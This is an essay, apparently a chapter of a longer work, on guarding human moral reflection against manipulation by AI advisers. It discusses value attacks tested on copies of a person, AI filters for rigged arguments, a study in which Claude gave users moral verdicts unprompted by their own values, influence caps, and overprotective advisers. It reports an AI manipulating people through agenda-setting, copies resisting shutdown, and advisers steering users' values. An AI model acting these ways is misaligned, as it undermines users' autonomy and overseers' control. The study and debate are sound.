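- **Unfairly persuasive arguments.** Some arguments may work by exploiting the way human minds are built. Gloor imagines a sweet, inspired by the Narnia stories, so delicious that people would give up everything else they value for more of it. To them this might feel like discovering a moral truth about sweets.
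- **Order effects.** If people grow more attached to their principles each time they get all their views to fit together, the considerations they meet first have an advantage.
- **Value attacks.** An outsider simulates Joe's environment in the hope of influencing his conclusions.
- **Pressure from the adviser.** Nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the adviser must already have one. Its choice of words, or of which objection to mention first, may push Joe in a direction that nobody intended.

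An attacker could rehearse a value attack on accurate copies of the target. Suppose any given message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of converting Joe to the attacker's cause. An attacker who can try 5,000 different messages on copies of Joe has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and then needs to send only that one to the real Joe. The message may contain nothing false, and Joe would find it convincing without knowing how many others had failed.

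### Making up one's mind too early or too late

Gloor places reflection strategies on a scale from conservative to open-minded. At the conservative end, people guard the convictions they already have, while at the open-minded end they put off forming convictions and try to learn as much as they can without favouring any view.

A very conservative strategy preserves mistakes. If Aristotle had gone into the mansion determined to keep his opinion of slavery, he would probably have come out with better arguments for it. Wei Dai worries that whole groups could entrench their views in this way. People often gain status by showing loyalty to a cause, so some may ask an AI to strengthen their faith, and others may copy them to avoid looking half-hearted. Someone he was debating expected people to want this kind of help but doubted that many would make themselves unable to change their minds, because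 the opinions that win status keep changing and anyone who had locked in last year's would be left out.

A very open-minded strategy fails differently, because if Joe refuses to hold on to anything, he has no grounds for turning down the sweet. He may also never finish reflecting. Gloor thinks that more time and information wouldn't change what it feels like to decide what to value, and that many people would still worry about doing it wrong. Eventually they have to commit to something.

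They may also find that their values are *under-defined*, meaning that their beliefs and psychology don't determine a single set of values. Gloor compares this to wanting to be athletically fit. Marathon runners and sprinters are both fit, in different ways, and no further research will show someone which of them she should imitate. She can choose one or be indifferent between them. If ten copies of Joe reflect in slightly different ways and reach five different conclusions, his values may be under-defined too.

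For a moral realist, the ideal time to form a conviction is when one knows enough to see the right answer. Gloor, who thinks moral realism is probably false, says there is no ideal time. Even an open-minded person has to use judgement to decide how to set up the reflection procedure. Joe has thought about cruelty all his life but has never designed experiments on copies of himself, so if he can trust his judgement about the experiments, he can surely trust it about cruelty.

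This is a good argument against putting everything off, though familiarity isn't always a sign of reliability. Slavery was very familiar to Aristotle, and he defended it. Joe could be conservative about a few things and open-minded about the rest. The convictions most worth guarding are probably those that protect the reflection itself, such as a refusal to take anything that would leave him unable to reconsider. He could then turn down the sweet without first refuting the case for it.

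### Why nobody can just ban persuasion

A community of people reflecting might try to protect its members by keeping them apart. Paul Christiano, who planned to decouple deliberation from competition, explained why they would lose too much. People have to talk to settle their disagreements. They also need others who know things they don't, and who can present a view better than someone who has never believed it. Contact with others also helps keep people sane, as the prisoners in China found when nobody in the cell would take their side.

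But the same conversations allow manipulation. Suppose Eastland and Westland have stopped fighting and send delegates to discuss what to do with the galaxies. An Eastlander describes how her grandparents starved during the war. The Westlanders may need to hear this. She may also have chosen the story because she knows they feel guilty about the famine, and left out that her grandparents started the war. Nobody could write a rule that allowed her to tell the story to inform the Westlanders but forbade her to tell it to exploit their guilt, since she may have told it for both reasons.

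The risk of manipulation also brings back some of the competition that the shield was meant to stop. If the Westlanders expect the Eastlanders to become cleverer and manipulate them, they have a reason to become cleverer first, perhaps by handing their thinking over to an AI they don't yet trust.

Christiano was not sure that this problem had a clean answer. He didn't think it would be enough for AI systems to do what their owners want, because an owner may want to manipulate someone. The two countries could agree early on that they won't race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation, or they could divide into smaller communities whose members make such agreements with one another. Small groups whose members trust one another might reason well this way. But if each group suspects the others of manipulation, the groups won't be able to share what they learn.

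Any such agreement would also favour some people over others. A ban on paid advertising hurts whoever has the most money, and a ban on shouting hurts those whose views are most persuasive when shouted. They will object, and try to use these advantages while they still can. In 2021, Dai wrote that a sane civilization would already have many people working out what counts as manipulation and how to enforce agreements against it, but he thought almost nobody was doing so.

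### Can an AI recognise a rigged argument?

Joe could ask his adviser to read his post and throw away anything manipulative. Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to do this, since it would have to distinguish philosophy that someone had designed to persuade from sound philosophy that happens to be persuasive. People can train a system for mathematics on proofs that a computer has checked, but for philosophy they would need examples labelled as sound or manipulative, and the labellers might have fallen for the manipulative ones.

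The person debating with Dai suggested that the AI adviser needn't know which arguments are sound. Suppose Joe gets a long letter from a friend arguing that only beauty matters. The adviser could warn him that the letter looks one-sided and that there are persuasive replies. Or it could tell him that a different letter would have convinced him of the opposite, and ask if he still wants to read this one. This would automate the test of whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content.

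Dai objected that people fall for bad counterarguments too. A clever enough adviser can always find a persuasive reply, so it would attach the warning to nearly every letter. If half of all letters were manipulative, and the adviser attached the warning to 99% of those and 95% of the honest ones, a letter with a warning would have only a 51% chance of being manipulative. Joe also couldn't safely read the replies, because his own adviser would have written them to persuade him. His friends might stop sending him arguments, for fear that his adviser would talk him into the opposite.

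The adviser would be more useful if it reported how hard it was to find a persuasive reply. If it can write an equally convincing letter for either side in a second, Joe should give the original letter little weight. If it needs a million attempts to write a good case against his friend, that is at least some evidence that his friend is right. But this test measures only what persuades Joe, so the adviser would also report an argument as strong if it was hard to answer because it exploited a weakness in all human minds.

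Dai and his opponent disagreed widely about how much this matters. His opponent guessed that AI persuasion had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, roughly a hundredth of the risk from AI systems that don't do what people intend. Dai thought the risk from such systems was at most five times the risk from persuasion, and perhaps no larger. His opponent called his own numbers "very fake". He reasoned that a catastrophe would require people to choose to use AI in this way, AI to be better at persuading people than at protecting them, and the damage to be enormous. He also said he could think of between 10 and 300 other dangers that sounded about as plausible. That is a fair reason not to panic about any one of them, but people who are shielded while they reflect have already dealt with many of the others.

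### Asking a machine who is right

People already ask AI systems for moral judgements. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might weaken someone's control over her life by giving her false beliefs, leading her to value judgements that don't reflect her own values, or leading her to act against her values.

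The researchers couldn't see users' real values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, they measured how much users left moral questions to the AI. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Mild cases included people who occasionally asked for the AI's opinion about values, while in severe cases people systematically handed over their moral judgement, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

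Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports in its summary of the research that about 1 conversation in 70 had mild potential for distorted value judgements and about 1 in 2,100 had severe potential. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, about 48,000 a day would have severe potential.

The severe rate is less certain than it looks. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case that the AI rated severe would count as agreement. Moderate cases were about ten times as common as severe ones. If the AI wrongly rated just 5% of them as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total.

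In typical cases, people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. Claude told them that their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic", or that they should leave, without asking what they wanted from the relationship. The users rarely argued. In the main sample, the researchers found no case where someone's value judgements had become distorted, but they could detect this only if the person expressed regret in the same conversation. Someone who has taken on another's values may not notice for years, and even a person who regrets the decision a month later is unlikely to return to the same chat to say so.

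It is also debatable how much of this is bad. Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover her values for herself, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering her even if it means well. They accept that deference is often harmless, as when a patient listens to her doctor. But friends also say things like "he's treating you terribly", and sometimes they are right. Unlike a friend, an AI has usually heard only one side of the quarrel, and it advises millions of people at once.

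Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, which is the more troubling finding for anyone planning a reflection. Approval was below average in the few cases with signs that someone's value judgements or actions had actually gone wrong. Developers often use people's ratings to train AI systems, so unless they correct for this, they may reward an adviser for giving verdicts. Joe's adviser might become opinionated in this way without anyone attacking it. Anthropic stresses that users weren't passive victims, since they asked for the verdicts and Claude obliged. Better filters on Joe's post wouldn't stop his adviser from giving him the verdicts he asks for.

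### Small steps

Even if nobody can reliably identify bad arguments, Joe can limit how much harm one of them does. He could allow himself to change only in small steps, approving each one before he takes it. Nobody could then do to him overnight what the dean did to Beth. Christiano wanted humanity to change gradually, and thought people should study philosophy and psychology at every stage for clues about how to take the next step.

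However, someone can approve every step and still object to where the steps lead. Suppose Joe's loyalty to his friends is 100 on some scale, and at each stage he is willing to give up one point to treat everyone more equally. After 100 approvals he has no loyalty left, which would have appalled the original Joe. He could keep a copy of his original self with the power to veto the whole series, but that copy would also veto anything he couldn't understand, as the Sumerian priest might have vetoed privacy. As a compromise, Joe could keep copies from several stages and have each one review the next ten steps together. That would catch a gradual slide sooner and still let Joe reach values the first copy couldn't understand.

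Smaller steps are also not automatically safer. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake that Joe doesn't notice, he has about a 37% chance of getting through without one. If he cuts every step in half and this only halves the risk of each, he has 200 steps at 0.5%, and his chance is still about 37%. His chance improves only if small mistakes are disproportionately easy to spot. If halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, his chance rises to about 61%. A reduction that large seems plausible for changes Joe can try out and undo, but not for an idea he can't forget once he has heard it.

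Someone also has to decide which steps to offer Joe. An adviser that can't push him ten points at once could offer him many small steps in one direction and none in the other, much as a chair can control a vote by setting the agenda.

### Sending a copy first

If a book contains ideas that Joe couldn't forget, he could have one copy of himself read it first while other copies, who haven't read it, watch how he behaves. If he becomes cruel or stops listening to objections, they don't open the book. Gloor suggests also using copies to detect order effects. Joe could have some of them read Derek Parfit, who wrote about personal identity and future people, before the blog LessWrong, and have others read the two in the opposite order. If the groups disagree afterwards, Joe knows that at least part of his own opinion depends on the order in which he read things.

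Getting the results out safely is difficult. In Gloor's environment the copies write up what they have learned, but if an argument has won a copy over, his report may pass it on. The supervisors could limit him to a one-word answer, such as "safe", "harmful" or "unsure". That would be too short to contain the argument, but it would also leave the answer unexplained. Joe would have to trust it, even though a copy who now lives for sweets would presumably answer "safe".

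So the supervisors have to rely more on what the copy does than on what he says. They could check whether he still keeps his promises, and test him the way Clare could test readers of the novel that makes people selfish. But if the copy comes back kind, thoughtful and convinced of something outrageous, the supervisors still have to decide whether he has learned something.

Gloor points out that the copies may not cooperate either. A copy who has taken up a new cause might refuse to let the supervisors switch him off, or try to recruit them to it. If the copies are conscious, they are also people, and it isn't clear that Joe is morally allowed to create a person in order to expose that person to an idea that might ruin their mind.

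### A cap on influence

Another safeguard is to limit how far an adviser may move someone, whether the influence is good or bad. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a formula for such a limit as one of five constraints on AI systems that affect what people want. Another constraint requires that the person be satisfied with the result when she looks back at the end. That constraint alone could allow an AI to inject someone with heroin, because she would predictably want more of it.

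The formula for the cap compares two courses of events. Let θ(t) stand for a person's preferences at time t. Let π be the AI's *policy*, which is its way of acting, and let π₀ be a baseline policy for comparison. The gap between them at time t is

Δ(t) = d( E[θ(t)] under π, E[θ(t)] under π₀ )

Here E means the expected value, or average over everything that might happen, and d is some measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran allow a policy only if it meets two conditions:

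Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is a budget for the total influence up to the final time T, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose we can describe Joe's preferences with a single number from 0 to 100, the weight he gives to the welfare of strangers. He starts at 50, and his adviser gradually moves him to 55. The budget B is 20 and the largest permitted gap δ is 5. The table compares the outcome with the adviser to three possible baselines, in which Joe has no adviser, has a human tutor, or spends his evenings watching angry videos.

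| Month | With the adviser | No adviser | Human tutor | Angry videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 53 | 48 |
| 2 | 54 | 50 | 56 | 46 |
| 3 | 55 | 50 | 59 | 44 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 | 62 | 42 |
| Total gap | | 16 | 14 | 36 |
| Largest gap | | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Within the cap? | | Yes | No | No |

The adviser does the same thing in each comparison. It is within the cap if Joe would otherwise have had no adviser. It breaks the cap when compared with the tutor, because it changes him too little, and when compared with the videos, because it keeps him from becoming callous. Anyone using the formula must first decide which of these lives is the normal one, and that depends on what they think is good for Joe.

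Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this. They say the baseline depends on culture and context, and suggest a human tutor as a possible standard for education. They also say that no intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a benchmark for language models' influence on people's views. They regard separating good influence from bad in a defensible and legitimate way as a central challenge.

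In Ruth's case, the baseline would include the neighbours in 1890s Utah who shunned anyone who spoke well of polygamy. Their pressure would therefore use up none of the budget, however much it changed her. An adviser who encouraged her to talk to other wives and hear out the elders, as Ann did, might use up all of it.

The formula has other odd consequences. If Joe's adviser falls silent after the fourth month and he stays at 55, the total gap reaches 21 in the fifth month and breaks the cap, though nothing more has happened to him. Any lasting change will eventually exceed a fixed cap, so the same cap can't cover the whole of a long reflection. Resetting the baseline to Joe's current position every few months would solve this, but ten resets would let the adviser take him from 50 to 100. The formula also compares averages, so an adviser equally likely to move Joe up or down 30 points would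 pass because its average effect would be zero.

Better mathematics could fix some of this, for example by comparing whole distributions instead of averages. A cap would still give people time to notice if an adviser was changing them quickly, but it wouldn't show whether the change was an improvement.

### Months or lifetimes

These safeguards all take time, and there may be little of it. MacAskill first imagined a reflection lasting thousands of years, but in his 2026 essay on viatopia he suggests that superintelligence could allow so much thinking that it might not need to last very long. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) reports an impression that people in the field now take seriously the idea of finishing in weeks or months.

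Torges thinks this mixes up two kinds of reflection. *Learning* means coming to have more accurate beliefs, and AI could speed it up enormously. *Becoming* means changing what one values and how one decides. AI can't do that for people, because hearing what they would value after reflection doesn't make them value it. Suppose an adviser tells a man that if he became a more whole person, he would see that his desire for revenge was ruining his life. He may believe the adviser and still want revenge. Torges thinks he could become that person only through experience and practice, which take place on the timescale of a human life.

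The adviser could instead predict what the man will choose. Torges replies that the prediction has to stay true after the man hears it. If he would have made the choice anyway, the prediction hasn't sped up his reflection, and if he makes it because of the prediction, the adviser has chosen for him. The man could also let the AI decide everything, but he would first have to choose between an AI that served his present values and one that served the values he would come to have.

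One objection is that a copy of Joe could do the living for him. If the copy's mind runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, it can live through forty years of friendships, mistakes and second thoughts in about two weeks, rather than just being told the result. But the Joe outside has aged by two weeks and still has his old values. In Gloor's environment he may hand over authority to the copy, but then he is again deferring to someone he doesn't fully understand. If everyone lived as a fast copy, no one would be left outside, and a society might fit centuries of real change into a few months. So Torges's argument sets a minimum amount of lived experience, which means a minimum number of calendar years only for people who keep their biological brains.

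Realists might expect the process to be quicker, since on their view the AI could find the moral facts. Torges accepts that finding them could go faster, but points out that people would still have to care about them. If the facts seemed abhorrent, people might refuse to act on them, and overcoming that resistance would also take time.

Learning and becoming aren't always so separate, since someone who finds out how pigs suffer may stop eating them that evening. But even a quick change takes time to evaluate. In the experiment on political persuasion, over half of the effect had gone within a month, so a reflection that ended after three weeks would include many opinions that people were about to lose. Torges's argument doesn't require 10,000 years, though. A few decades would be enough for people to live with a new value, have doubts about it and see how it affected their friends.

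Torges also expects people to start deferring to AI about facts very soon, because it will keep being right and those who defer quickly will do better than those who don't. That seems likely, and deferring will often be sensible. But people who are used to asking AI about facts may start asking it what matters, as some of Claude's users already do. Torges would like AI to act more like a mentor, coach or friend, who encourages and warns people but leaves them to make the changes themselves. People would still have to learn to tell whether its influence was good for them, as they do with human friends.

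### The harm of too much protection

An adviser can also wrong people by keeping them as they are. Nora Ammann, who told the stories of the people who came to love jazz, argues that preventing legitimate changes of value can harm people. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if it satisfied all their present wants, because it would use arbitrary power over them and deny them a say in what sort of people they became. Ammann adds that hardly anyone would agree to such a rule without knowing their own place in that society. And since people have often been wrong about what matters, they need room to find out when they are wrong again.

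AI could do this kind of harm without forbidding anything. Ammann imagines a man who asks his AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant looks for whatever best fits his existing values, he will probably enjoy the suggestion, but he is less likely to come across something he never knew he could love. Ammann also describes a company that uses AI to sort job applications by fixed criteria. A human recruiter might meet an unusual candidate and realize that the company had been looking for the wrong thing. The AI applies the criteria more efficiently, so nobody finds out that the criteria were wrong.

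An adviser meant to protect people's deepest values would in practice have to protect what they say and do now, including their mistakes, because neither they nor the adviser knows exactly what those values are. If deepest values should never change, and what looks like a change is only a better grasp of what people wanted all along, then protecting those values would do no harm, but the adviser would first have to know what they are.

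A strict cap on influence carries the same danger. Kanwal and Tran discuss an even stricter rule, from Carroll and colleagues, which allows an AI's policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that it would often be the only policy that does. An adviser that followed this rule would never manipulate Joe, but would rarely tell him anything interesting.

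Ammann thinks exploitation is the more pressing danger now, and commercial incentives support that view. But overprotection is harder to notice. Suppose Ann had owned an assistant in 1890 whose job was to keep outsiders from tampering with her values. It would have seen that her talks with the other wives were making her doubt plural marriage, and it might have suggested she spend her afternoons with someone else. She would have kept her old beliefs and probably been grateful. To avoid this, the assistant would have to tell her what it was keeping from her and let her talk to the other wives anyway.
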